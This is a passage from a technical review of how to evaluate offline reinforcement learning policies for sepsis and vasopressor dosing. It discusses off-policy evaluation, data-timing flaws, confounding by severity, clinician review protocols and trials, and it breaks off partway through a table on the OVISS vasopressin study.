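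All four weighted intervals include the clinicians' 94.1, so this method does not show that any of the policies is better than current care. The FQE intervals are much narrower, but they clearly leave out part of the uncertainty, because three of the four do not contain their own estimate.

Effective sample size (ESS) falls as time steps get shorter because the policy and doctors have more decisions on which to disagree. Shorter steps capture brief hypotension that longer ones miss, but they leave a smaller effective sample for estimating how often it occurs.

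Choosing the policy with the highest estimated survival can mean choosing the one with the least evidence. Among Sun and Tang's candidates, estimated survival was close to 100% when the effective sample size (ESS) was small and declined as ESS rose. They therefore set a minimum ESS before choosing, although they picked the cut-offs by hand. They also mixed 10% of the doctors' behavior into each policy, so that when a doctor's treatment differed from the policy's, the patient's weight was multiplied by 0.1 instead of zero. The weighted estimates apply to that mixture, and a hospital using the unmixed policy could see more harm.

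Some studies combine importance weighting with a fitted model. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose doses and a separate value model choose among them. Their estimated gain over clinicians was 0.214, with a 95% interval of 0.091 to 0.300. They capped extreme ratios, though fewer than for a policy that always took the dose with the highest predicted value. They also warn that multiplying ratios over a stay can concentrate the weight on a few patients. If that happens, the combined estimate depends mostly on the fitted model, and its agreement with FQE is weak confirmation because FQE is also a fitted model.

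Rare treatments can also lower ESS. In Rhee's study of 44,894 stroke patients in Korea, they reduced it to about 94, or 0.21%, even though each patient had only two decisions. Rhee recommends an ESS of at least 10% of patients before relying on importance weighting. Only the eight-hour policy in the table above meets this threshold. For rare harms, the absolute ESS matters more than the percentage, since 10% of 500 patients is only 50, while 1% of 100,000 is 1,000.

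### A gain that disappeared

Because the ESS was so low, Rhee relied on FQE. The reward was based mainly on disability after the stroke, with each point on the standard seven-level score counting as 0.167. At one year, the learned policy appeared to beat doctors by 0.0133 (p = 0.001). An E-value indicates how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. Rhee's approximate E-value was 11.4, which would normally suggest a robust finding.

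Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's disability from patient information that excluded treatment. When the reward was the difference between actual and predicted disability, the policy's advantage became −0.0004. Rhee estimates that this adjustment could remove up to 27% of a real treatment effect, far too little to explain the change.

Rhee attributes the original gain to the severity of illness contained in the reward. But a prediction from baseline information does not depend on which drugs a patient later receives, so subtracting it should not change the difference between two correctly evaluated policies. Because the gain disappeared after the subtraction, the original FQE estimate seems to have reflected differences between patients rather than effects of treatment. A sepsis team can run the same check on a measure of harm by subtracting the hypotension predicted on arrival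 and seeing whether the policy still appears safer than doctors.

### Measurements taken after the treatment

Off-policy evaluation assumes that the recorded state describes the patient before the doctor chose a dose. Dividing records into fixed time windows can break this assumption. The timeline below shows an invented patient, with MAP in mm Hg and norepinephrine in µg per kilogram per minute.

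| | 04:00–08:00 | 08:00–09:00 | 09:00–10:00 | 10:00–12:00 | 12:00–16:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 72 | 72 | 54 | 76 | 76 |
| Norepinephrine | None | None | None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Four-hour window | First | Second | Second | Second | Third |

A patient's doctor started norepinephrine at 10:00 because her mean arterial pressure (MAP) had fallen to 54 mmHg, and her MAP then rose to 76. Her MAP averaged 72 in the first window, 69.5 in the second and 76 in the third, so the drug's effect looks very different depending on which measurements the software pairs with the dose.

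| Source of the state | State | Dose | Next state | Apparent effect on MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same window as the dose | MAP 69.5 | 0.10 | MAP 76 | Up 6.5 |
| Window before the dose | MAP 72 | 0.10 | MAP 69.5 | Down 2.5 |
| Last reading before the dose | MAP 54 | 0.10 | MAP 76 | Up 22 |

Most sepsis studies have used the first pairing. Half of the period averaged to get 69.5 came after the norepinephrine started, so no doctor could have known that figure when choosing the dose. Shengpu Tang and colleagues investigated this problem in *Off by a Beat* (2026), published in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to Emory University, they found it in 80% of the papers on reinforcement learning for sepsis that they examined, including their own earlier work.

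The flaw would lead to overtreatment or undertreatment in nearly half of patient states. In simulations based on clinical data, a policy trained with the flaw left mortality unchanged, while removing the flaw reduced mortality by 8–10%. The university does not specify whether that reduction is relative or absolute. If 20 of every 100 patients would otherwise die, a relative reduction would save about two, and an absolute one would save eight to ten.

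Ordinary testing does not reveal the flaw if the test records are misaligned in the same way. A policy can score well by using averages that include the patient's response to treatment, but those measurements do not exist yet when treatment is chosen at the bedside.

Tang and colleagues correct this by shifting the doses one step, which gives the second pairing, so that the algorithm uses only earlier measurements. But in this example, the shift makes norepinephrine appear to lower blood pressure, because the fall that prompted the treatment is now in the same window as the treatment. A safety cost for any time below 65 in the next state would also count the hour of hypotension against the drug that ended it.

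### Fixed windows and real decision times

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often this reversal happens. They searched the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions for abnormal glucose readings followed by a matching change in the insulin rate. Even with states taken from the previous window, more than 70% of these pairs were in the wrong order because the reading and the response fell within the same window.

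Short windows do not prevent this when staff respond quickly. The median delay between a high glucose reading and an insulin increase was 14 minutes. A reading and a response 14 minutes apart have a 77% chance of falling in the same one-hour window and a 94% chance of falling in the same four-hour window.

Frost and colleagues then tested the consequences on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. A competent but imperfect policy generated the training records, making decisions at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours. The team trained three algorithms on the original records and on versions with fixed time steps, then ran the resulting policies on virtual patients not used for training.

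Policies trained on four-hour windows performed up to 60% worse than those trained on the original records, and all of them did worse than the policy that had generated the data. On records with two-hour or four-hour windows, FQE predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved, but its predictions were reasonably accurate on the original records.

These effects may be larger or smaller in sepsis. The simulated decisions came about once an hour regardless of the patient's condition, so a four-hour window merged three or four of them. Doctors return sooner to a patient who is deteriorating. Nurses may also adjust norepinephrine several times an hour, so four-hour windows could distort vasopressor data at least as much as they did the simulated data. Frost and colleagues found fixed time steps in 43 of the 50 healthcare studies they reviewed.

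Like Tang and colleagues, they found that a policy can look good on distorted records and fail in practice. The two studies differ on how far a one-step shift solves the problem. The shift keeps later measurements out of the state, but it can still reverse cause and effect, as the insulin data show.

Sun and Tang had already applied the shift when they compared step lengths. Their best overall results came from one- and two-hour steps, which fits the harm Frost and colleagues found from longer windows. But Sun and Tang could test their policies only on records divided into windows. When they evaluated each policy at its own step length, the FQE estimate was highest for the eight-hour policy. This could happen if coarse records make coarse policies look better than they are.

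A safer approach is to keep the actual decision times. If a time $\Delta t$ passes before the next decision, the discount factor becomes $\gamma^{\Delta t}$, and the safety cost is the harm recorded during that interval. The invented patient's record then includes a decision at 10:00 with a MAP of 54, after the hour of hypotension. *Insulin4RL* (2026) provides a data set of intensive-care insulin decisions for such work, and warns that claims about safety may not hold if the evaluation departs too far from the irregular timing of real care.

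### What formal verification proves

Formal verification can calculate a policy's exact results in a model of the patient. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, illustrates the calculation with a small example. A treatment in the first state leads to survival with a probability of 0.3 and to a second state with a probability of 0.7. From the second state, treatment leads to survival with a probability of 0.8. The probability of survival is therefore

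$$0.3+0.7\times0.8=0.86$$

COOL-MC does this for much larger models. It follows the policy's choice in every state that a patient can reach, then passes the resulting network of probabilities to a program that solves it. Gross applied it to ICU-Sepsis, the simulated environment that Zhang and Mi also used. ICU-Sepsis has 716 patient states built from the records of about 17,000 patients.

Survival probability in this model ranges from 63.3% under the worst possible policy to 87.51% under the best. Gross's trained policy reached the maximum, which was expected because Gross had first taught the network to copy the best policy and then replaced any inferior choice during further training.

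The method is more useful for questions about safety. No policy in ICU-Sepsis can reduce the share of patients who reach a low-pressure state (the lowest quarter of MAP values) below 52.7%. A team could therefore learn before training anything that no policy can meet a 50% limit in the model. The same method can calculate the chance that a policy will withhold vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure.

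Gross also found a possible weakness not reflected in the survival figure. The amount of fluid given in the previous four hours was the most important input in 93.4% of states, so the policy may mostly be continuing or adjusting the last dose. Another possible explanation is that the network was given only 716 patient descriptions and used the fluid figure to tell them apart. Either strategy could fail with real patients, whose conditions vary much more.

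These calculations are exact for the model, but the model's probabilities are estimates. If the 0.8 in the small example came from 8 survivors among 10 patients, its 95% interval runs from 0.44 to 0.97. The overall chance of survival, calculated as 0.86, could then be anywhere from about 0.61 to 0.98. The calculations also wouldn't reveal errors caused by unrecorded reasons for treatment or misaligned records. ICU-Sepsis describes care between 2001 and 2012, and Gross warns against using its results to guide medical practice.

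### What a credible safety estimate reports

A team that presents a safety estimate to a hospital should include the following:

- **The exact policy.** The evaluation should include any runtime filter and leave out doctors' behavior that the team mixed in only to make the calculation work.
- **Each harm in its own units.** For hypotension, this could be hours below 65 per patient, next to the recorded figure for doctors. Deaths need a separate estimate.
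- **The upper end of the interval.** An estimate of 1.7 hypotensive steps with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 2.6 does not establish that a policy meets a budget of 2.
- **The evidence behind the weights.** This means the ESS for each day, the largest patient's share of the weight, the proportion of ratios capped and the number of harmful events observed.
- **The timing of the data.** Readers need to know when each measurement and dose occurred, how the team paired them, and whether it calculated harm from the original readings.
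- **A second method and a check on known results.** FQE should reproduce the doctors' recorded outcomes when it evaluates the doctors' own treatment. If it and importance weighting disagree about the new policy, the safety claim remains unproven.
- **Simple comparisons.** The team should evaluate random doses and no treatment in the same way, because a method that makes either look safe is unreliable.
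- **Results for the sickest patients.** They receive the most treatment, and a good average can hide harm to them.
- **Variation from rebuilding the policy.** When Gottesman and colleagues grouped the same patients again from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatments. An interval for one finished policy leaves this variation out.
- **Patients from another hospital.** The team should fix the policy, the budget and the method of evaluation before looking at their outcomes.

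## Inspecting what the policy recommends

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

A policy's estimated value does not show which doses it recommends, or to which patients. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) examined the AI Clinician's recommendations after noticing an odd result in its published evaluation. The developers had rebuilt their model 500 times and estimated the value of several policies each time. In most of those estimates, never giving fluid or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors' treatment.

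Jeter and colleagues built their own version from 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both treatments, using one-hour steps. About 40% of these patients died, while the best policy's estimated value corresponded to a mortality of about 30%. They plotted this policy's recommendations for one patient against the patient's blood pressure. Between hours 20 and 35, the policy recommended no treatment, although mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg for much of that time.

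Komorowski and colleagues replied that a different model's recommendations for a single "cherry-picked" patient could not show how the AI Clinician behaves. They also found the patient's actual treatment very unusual, because doctors had tolerated a MAP of 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor. They suspected that something not recorded in the data explained this, and that the patient perhaps did not belong in the training set.

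Komorowski and colleagues are right in their reply that this example does not prove the AI Clinician is flawed. But they added that they had not excluded such patients from their data, so their policy could have learned from similar records. The example also shows that a good score can coincide with hours of untreated hypotension.

They explained that importance weighting, when applied to the no-drug policy, discards every patient who received a drug, which leaves only the healthiest. They argued that this bias could not explain the AI Clinician's own score, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. That does not follow, because a patient's treatment is most likely to match any policy throughout when the stay is short. Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, counted the matches for a similar policy. On average, only 25 of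 3,855 test patients had received the recommended treatment throughout, and their stays averaged 3.7 steps instead of 13.

The other main evidence for the AI Clinician was that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to its recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues plotted the same relationship for a learned policy, for random doses and for no treatment. All three produced the same U-shaped curve, and for vasopressors the curves were indistinguishable. The sickest patients receive very large doses, which are far from almost anything a policy recommends, so mortality rises with distance from the recommended dose even when the policy is useless. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged a further weakness in their graph. It averaged differences over a stay, so a patient who received a litre more than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match.

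The two sides also disagreed about what counts as an error. Jeter and colleagues held that giving a vasopressor to a patient with normal blood pressure is always harmful. Komorowski and colleagues replied that giving low doses to more patients, with less fluid, might be an improvement, and cited a trial in which early norepinephrine controlled shock more often. The 2026 guideline's preference for earlier vasopressors does not justify giving them to patients with normal blood pressure. A reviewer can establish that a recommendation departs from practice, but must find out what in the data led to it before deciding whether it is a mistake.

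### Confounding by severity

The most common misleading pattern is that sicker patients receive more treatment. Suppose 200 patients have a MAP of 58, and doctors give norepinephrine mainly to the severely ill.

| Patients | Given norepinephrine | Deaths | Not given it | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately ill | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 12 (15%) |
| Severely ill | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
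| All | 100 | 42 (42%) | 100 | 24 (24%) |

Mortality is lower with norepinephrine in both groups, but in the bottom row the drug seems to raise it from 24% to 42%. A policy whose inputs do not distinguish the two groups would withhold the drug from all of these hypotensive patients. If the differences within each group are due to the drug, 37.5% of the patients would die under this policy, compared with 33% under the doctors' decisions and 30% if everyone received the drug.

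Recording severity lets the algorithm compare equally ill patients, but this solves the problem only if doctors left some severely ill patients untreated. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The algorithm had almost no data on what happens to these patients without treatment, so it rated minimal treatment above the aggressive treatments that had often ended in death.

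Gottesman and colleagues found a different fault in an algorithm that decided only when to put patients on a ventilator. It chose ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did, because it had learned to recognize patients who needed more care and ventilation was the only treatment it could choose. The overuse disappeared once it could also give fluid and vasopressors. A policy that controls only norepinephrine could similarly overuse it in patients who need fluid.

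Factors that influenced treatment but are missing from the data are harder to detect. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* describes a simulation of sepsis in which Oberst and Sontag (2019) hid each patient's glucose and diabetes status from the algorithm. Two methods of off-policy evaluation gave optimistic estimates for the learned policy, but it performed poorly when they ran it in the simulator. Researchers working with real patient records have no simulator to check such estimates against, and the records omit many more than two variables.

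### Severity inside the reward

Rhee argues that severity can also mislead through the reward. Besides disability one year after a stroke, Rhee studied a reward that combined disability at three months with a penalty for deterioration within 72 hours. Rhee again subtracted the value predicted from patients' condition before treatment, this time from either part of the reward or from both. The table shows the policy's estimated advantage over doctors; the lower left figure follows from Rhee's average effects.

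| Penalty for early deterioration | Disability as recorded | Disability minus prediction |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | +0.0101 | −0.0065 |
| Minus prediction | About +0.006 | +0.0025 |

With both adjustments, the advantage was no longer distinguishable from zero (p = 0.291), although the first result looks convincing by the usual standards (p = 0.0002, with an approximate E-value of 18.4). The initial advantage was small, at about 0.06 points on the disability scale.

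Rhee concludes that the apparent gain came from severity in the reward. The figures could also mean only that the estimate was unstable. Changing just the final reward moved the estimate by 0.017, more than the whole gain, and adjusting the penalty as well moved it partly back. Under either explanation, the records do not support the claim that the policy is better than doctors.

The same adjustment removed a pattern among hospitals. Estimates taken directly from training suggested that the policy would help most at hospitals whose doctors disagreed with it most (a correlation of −0.50 across 20 hospitals). With the adjusted reward, the correlation was −0.03, so a team that had used the first figure to choose hospitals for a trial would have been relying on noise.

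### Toxic mimicry

Doctors also reduce vasopressors when they and the family decide to stop prolonging a patient's life. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) cites a review in which the share of intensive-care deaths that followed withdrawal of treatment ranged from 0% to 84%. A model trained to copy doctors could learn from these cases that the sickest patients should get less treatment, which Ren and Liao call toxic mimicry.

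MedDT and HCT-RL are two models trained on MIMIC-III. MedDT learns to predict the doctor's next dose from the patient's measurements, the earlier doses and a target for future reward. HCT-RL does not use the earlier doses as input, gives less weight to common treatment choices, and uses conservative Q-learning. MedDT did better on both standard measures. Its error in predicting doctors' doses was less than a seventh of HCT-RL's, and its FQE estimate was 65.3, compared with 63.4 for HCT-RL.

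Ren and Liao then changed selected measurements in the test records and watched how the recommendations moved.

| Change to the record | MedDT | HCT-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise added to creatinine | Doses moved by 0.060 on average | Doses moved by 0.032 |
| Lactate set to 15 levels, from low to very high | Treatment fell by about 15%, then partly recovered | Treatment rose by about 10% |
| MAP lowered, first alone and then with rising heart rate and lactate | Almost the same vasopressor response both times | Stronger response when all three worsened |

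The lactate result is alarming, because a rising lactate normally calls for more treatment. However, it does not clearly support Ren and Liao's statement that vasopressor doses fell, because they measured fluid and vasopressor together, as the square root of the sum of their squares. If fluid drops from 4 units to 3 while vasopressor rises from 3 to 3.5, this measure falls from 5 to about 4.6, although the patient gets more vasopressor. The test with MAP provides better evidence because it measured vasopressor alone. When Ren and Liao repeated that test on MIMIC-IV, a later set of records, MedDT recommended less vasopressor for low pressure with a fast heart rate and high lactate than for low pressure by itself.

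The baseline is also questionable. The 15% fall and the 10% rise are both relative to the response at the lowest lactate level, which was two standard deviations below the mean. If lactate averaged 2.5 mmol per litre with a standard deviation of 2, that level would be −1.5 mmol per litre, which is impossible.

MedDT may plausibly have learned the fall by copying withdrawal of care, but Ren and Liao only inferred this. The records contain hardly any patients whose lactate is very high while every other measurement stays the same, so MedDT may instead have been extrapolating. MIMIC-III's bedside charts include orders limiting treatment for many patients, and a team could retrain the model without those patients to see whether the fall disappears. The team could also give MedDT several targets for future reward, since a model given survival as its target should rely less on records that end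 in planned deaths.

HCT-RL differs from MedDT in several ways at once, so its better results do not show which changes helped. Hiding earlier doses also has a drawback, as Jia and colleagues added the previous dose as an input to prevent abrupt changes. Keeping recommendations steady when creatinine readings are noisy is not always desirable either, because creatinine measures kidney function and matters when a doctor judges how much fluid a patient can clear.

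Despite these problems, changing one measurement at a time is one of the most useful checks because it shows the direction of a policy's response. The AI Clinician's developers instead ranked variables by how well they predicted whether it would recommend a drug. Such a ranking doesn't show direction, because mean arterial pressure could come first whether the policy responds to falling pressure by raising the vasopressor dose or by stopping the drug.

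In *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU*, Chun (2026) used 54,551 MIMIC-IV stays to check whether policies from three training methods recommended more vasopressor at lower mean arterial pressure. All three did, as they should. This check is easy to pass, since one of the methods only imitates doctors. The estimated values were too uncertain to rank the policies. To avoid testing patients with impossible combinations of measurements, a team can also compare pairs of real patients who are alike except for the measurement in question.

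### Reviewing the situations where doctors disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, reduced 102,844 hourly time points, too many for a clinician to review, to 19 situations. Each situation is a group of similar patients with a MAP below 65 for whom doctors made different choices, with at least two treatments each given to more than ten patients. The policy chooses among no treatment, fluid, vasopressor or both in these situations and follows usual practice everywhere else, so a clinician can read the whole policy on one page.

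Zhang and colleagues trained a policy under each of three rewards and examined where they departed from doctors.

| Situation | What doctors tended to do | What the policies recommended |
|---|---|---|
| 2: MAP just under 65, other measurements unremarkable | Vasopressor, with or without fluid | No treatment, under two of the three rewards |
| 6: High recent doses of both treatments, high oxygen needs | Vasopressor, with or without fluid | Both |
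| 17 and 18: Lowest MAP, high lactate | Divided | No treatment, under two of the three rewards |

The first recommendation is reasonable, since doctors may have been treating a reading that was not harming the patient. In one case, a doctor had responded to a drop in blood pressure although lactate was normal, and Zhang and colleagues thought the patient might have tolerated the drop. The second recommendation is questionable because more fluid could enter lungs that are already working poorly.

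The recommendations for situations 17 and 18 are the most worrying. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients usually did badly regardless of treatment, so the algorithm estimated little benefit from treating them. That might explain the recommendations of a policy trained to reduce deaths, but one of the two policies was trained to raise MAP, which vasopressors usually do within minutes. If that policy showed no benefit in the patients with the lowest pressure, the more likely reason is confounding by severity or withdrawal of care.

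In another of their patients, blood pressure had probably dropped because of sedation for a breathing tube, and the doctor gave only a vasopressor. Lactate was high, so the patient might have benefited from fluid as well. Even if the policy has no input for sedation, a reviewer can recognize it and judge whether the policy's different recommendation still makes sense.

In response to clinicians' comments, Zhang and colleagues added measurements and restricted the policy to patients with a MAP below 65. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) likewise treats clinicians' review as a repeated part of study design. Zhang and colleagues' approach uses only ten patients, so three deaths are compatible with a true mortality anywhere from 7% to 65%. Searching for disagreement also cannot reveal mistakes that doctors share, such as a widespread failure to treat very low pressure.

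### Filtering abrupt changes and ranking disagreements

Roggeveen and colleagues added two further tools in their study of ventilator settings. The first is a filter that lets each setting move only one level from its current value, which prevents sudden jumps without anyone having to list the dangerous ones. A team would have to adapt it for vasopressors. With the five dose levels that Jia and colleagues used, one move can still raise a patient's dose from 0.27 to 0.786. The filter can also raise the dose too slowly. A patient with collapsing blood pressure would need three moves to get from no drug to 0.27, and if the policy decides every four hours, the third move comes eight hours after the first.

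The second tool, delta-Q, is the model's estimated value for the policy's choice minus its estimated value for the doctor's. Roggeveen and colleagues propose using sudden changes in delta-Q to alert doctors that a patient needs another look. Delta-Q is better suited to picking cases for review and should not be used to judge the doctor. An unfiltered policy always takes the choice with the highest estimated value, so its delta-Q is never negative, even when the doctor was right.

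Looking at the values themselves also exposed a fault in one model. It ranked in the top tenth on every score, but it rated the combination of high ventilator pressure and 80–100% oxygen far below all the others. Its recommendations looked clinically reasonable, but Roggeveen and colleagues thought this bias could make the model unsuitable for use. Illness severity may explain the bias too, since doctors reserve such settings for patients whose lungs are failing.

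### New hospitals and small groups of patients

A policy may look sensible in data from the hospital where it was trained but not in data from elsewhere. In the Boston records, patients who received less fluid than the AI Clinician recommended died more often. Jeter and colleagues pointed out that in the database from other American hospitals, patients who received up to 1.2 litres less than recommended died no more often. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the Boston test set was much smaller and that trials had not settled whether restricting fluid is harmful. Both points are fair, but the data from the other hospitals still provide no evidence that the recommended amounts of fluid were better than smaller ones.

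The two databases Ren and Liao used come from the same Boston medical center and cover some of the same years, so their test on MIMIC-IV is not a test at another hospital. Averaged over five training runs, MedDT's sensitivity to creatinine noise hardly changed (0.060 and 0.062). Its response to combined deterioration got worse, going from no difference in vasopressor dose to a smaller dose.

Ren and Liao cite a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine* in which Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues reported problems with moving sepsis policies from intensive care to emergency care. Such problems are to be expected because an intensive-care policy may depend on laboratory results, a recorded fluid balance and a previous dose, and a patient who has just arrived may have none of these. Emergency doctors also make most of their decisions within the first four-hour step. The review *Artificial Intelligence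 to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* adds that changes in practice over time can make such tools less accurate, even in the hospital that supplied the data.

Small groups of patients pose a similar problem within one hospital. *Fair Reinforcement Learning for Maternal Sepsis Treatment* (Carey, McInerney and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a published sepsis dosing model is fair to patients whose sepsis is linked to pregnancy. Pregnancy lowers creatinine, so a value that adds no SOFA points can already mean kidney trouble. The records also contain few such patients. If 100 of them stayed for 14 steps each, they would supply 1,400 decisions for the AI Clinician's 750 groups and 25 dose combinations, or about one decision for every 13 group-dose pairs. The policy's recommendations for them would be based almost entirely on data from other patients.

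Ren and Liao warn that toxic mimicry could harm some ethnic and social groups more than others, because end-of-life decisions differ between groups, but they did not measure this. Rhee found that estimated treatment effects varied irregularly with age and sex, but attributed this to extrapolation from sparse data. A team that reports results by subgroup should therefore state how many patients and treatment decisions each result is based on.

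### A review protocol

The reviewers should be intensive-care clinicians who did not build the policy. For each case, they see the record up to the decision and two treatments, the doctor's and the policy's, unlabeled and in random order. The policy's treatment should already have passed through any runtime filter. The team hides the outcome, because knowing that a patient died makes almost any decision look worse.

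Two reviewers answer independently:

- Would you give either of these treatments?
- Could either cause serious harm before the next decision?
- What else would you want to know about this patient?

They then read the clinical notes and say whether the doctor had a reason that was not in the data available to the policy. The table lists suggested cases to sample and findings that should stop the project. Its numbers are a starting point, and the team should set its own before anyone sees a case.

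| Cases | Finding that should stop the project |
|---|---|
| 150 random decisions | Both reviewers call three or more of the policy's choices dangerous |
| 50 with a MAP below 55 for which the policy recommends little or no treatment | Reviewers find no good reason for most of them |
| 50 with the highest lactate or SOFA | Treatment falls as illness worsens, even after the team removes patients receiving end-of-life care |
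| 50 with the largest delta-Q | Most trace back to missing or mistimed data |
| 50 from each new hospital and each important subgroup | Dangerous choices are clearly more common than in the random sample |

Reviewing random cases is not enough to establish safety. If reviewers find nothing dangerous in 150 cases, dangerous recommendations could still make up about 2% of decisions. Over a stay of 14 steps, that rate could expose a quarter of patients to at least one dangerous recommendation. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases. Software therefore has to search all the records for hazards that can be defined in advance, such as those defined by Festor and colleagues, while clinicians concentrate on the cases most likely to reveal new ones.

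A dangerous recommendation with a known cause need not end the project. If the policy doubles a dose because of a faulty blood-pressure reading, the team can correct the input and repeat the review with new cases. The problem is harder to fix if the policy withholds norepinephrine from the sickest patients because the records contain almost no comparable patients who went untreated. A filter can force the policy to recommend some of the drug, but the team still can't determine the right dose from the records.

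## Testing with clinicians and patients

Testing a policy with clinicians and patients can show how doctors respond to its advice and what then happens to patients, which records cannot show. A team can test in stages, starting with those that carry the least risk.

| Stage | What happens | What it can show about harm | What it can show about benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The policy makes recommendations from live hospital data, but nobody sees them | How often it recommends a hazardous dose, and whether its inputs arrive on time | Nothing, because doctors choose every treatment |
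| Simulation | Doctors treat a mannequin or an invented patient with the policy's advice | Whether doctors catch bad advice | Whether advice changes prescriptions, but not whether patients do better |
| Supervised use | Doctors see the advice for real patients and make the final decision | Frequent harms, delays and extra work | Very little without a comparison group |
| Randomized trial | Chance determines which patients or hospitals get the advice | Differences in harm, if the harm is common enough | Differences in patients' outcomes |

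Silent running often exposes problems with data. A lactate result may carry the time the nurse drew the blood, although the laboratory reported it 40 minutes later. A policy trained on such records relies on a result that isn't available yet when the policy is used. But silent running cannot test the treatment. If the policy recommends stopping norepinephrine at a MAP of 52 mm Hg and the doctor raises the dose, the patient's recovery reflects the doctor's choice. Supervised use tests the treatment, but on few patients. If none of 50 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be about 6%.

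Few policies have been tested with clinicians or patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning published between 2016 and 2026. Of these, 45 relied entirely on historical records, two used simulated environments and three included a prospective trial in people.

None of the three trials concerned intensive care, so they don't show whether a policy can safely choose vasopressor doses for a patient in shock. One was a proof-of-concept trial of insulin dosing for type 2 diabetes. Average glucose in its 16 hospital patients fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol per litre, but there was no comparison group. Another trial tested software that adjusts deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. The third was a feasibility study of a digital treatment program for incontinence after prostate surgery.

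### Which recommendations doctors stop

Developers often say that a doctor will make the final decision. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested how well this safeguard works in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors each assessed six simulated patients with sepsis in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse.

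For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour, saw a recommendation and chose again. The doctor then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves but told the doctors that they came from an AI system that had performed well on past records. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, for a total of 228 cases across all doctors.

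| | Unsafe recommendations (76) | Safe recommendations (152) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop it | 83% (95% interval 75 to 91) | 29% (21 to 37) |
| Doctor would stop it or asked for senior help | 92% (86 to 98) | Not reported |
| Doctor asked for senior help after seeing it | 57% | 36% |

The study's abstract reports a 92% rejection rate for unsafe advice, but this includes doctors who asked for a second opinion without stopping the recommendation. A senior colleague would probably have rejected such extreme advice. However, doctors had asked for help in 40% of cases before they saw any recommendation, so some of these requests may have been unrelated to spotting an error. The difference between 83% and 92% was also not statistically significant.

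Doctors can reject a recommendation and still be influenced by it. Festor and colleagues found that vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.01 µg per kilogram per minute after safe advice and 0.08 after unsafe advice. They also measured what fraction of the way doctors moved from their first dose towards the recommended one, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice. The same fraction produces a larger change when the recommended dose is further away. A doctor who starts at 0.10 and moves a fifth of the way ends at 0.11 if the recommended dose is 0.15, but at 0.18 if it is 0.50. The doctors who were influenced most did tend to ask for help.

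Explanations did not seem to help doctors catch errors. The 19 doctors with usable eye-tracking data glanced at the AI screen 37% more often when its advice was unsafe than when it was safe, but they did not glance more often at the explanations on it. They also did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor significantly more often. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors who had stopped the recommendation then accepted it.

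These results probably overstate how well doctors would catch errors in practice. The unsafe recommendations were extreme overdoses or underdoses, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate the share of them that doctors stopped. The doctors were also under no time pressure and made one decision per patient. Smaller errors would be harder to spot because the doctors' own first doses for the same patient varied widely. If some doctors would give norepinephrine at 0.05 and others at 0.20, a mistaken recommendation of 0.20 would look like an ordinary difference of opinion.

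For a rough estimate of what a doctor's review adds, suppose that 2% of a policy's recommendations are dangerous and doctors perform as they did in the simulation. Out of 1,000 recommendations, doctors would stop about 17 of the 20 dangerous ones, along with 284 of the 980 safe ones. Over a 14-step stay, about a quarter of patients would have at least one dangerous recommendation. Review would reduce the share with one that nobody stops to about 5%, which is much lower but still too high.

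A runtime filter does not fully make up for the errors doctors miss, because it is best at catching the extreme doses that doctors also catch. Moderate errors can pass both checks. A safety case should therefore rely on doctors to catch only the kinds of errors they have been shown to catch. Further simulations could vary the size of the errors and include interruptions and several decisions for the same patient.

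### OVISS and earlier vasopressin

The most prominent recent policy for septic shock concerns vasopressin, a second vasopressor that doctors add when norepinephrine is not enough. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (the OVISS study), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. They trained it on records of 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on another 628 patients from those hospitals and 10,217 from 227 other hospitals.

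The reward combined death in hospital with changes in lactate, MAP, SOFA and the norepinephrine dose. None of these components directly measures the harms of vasopressin, such as poor blood flow to the fingers or bowel. The original SOFA score doesn't add points for vasopressin either. If the reward favors less norepinephrine, as seems likely, replacing some norepinephrine with vasopressin increases the reward without any penalty for the added drug. That may partly explain why the policy recommended vasopressin so widely.

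| In the 10,217 outside patients | Doctors | Policy |
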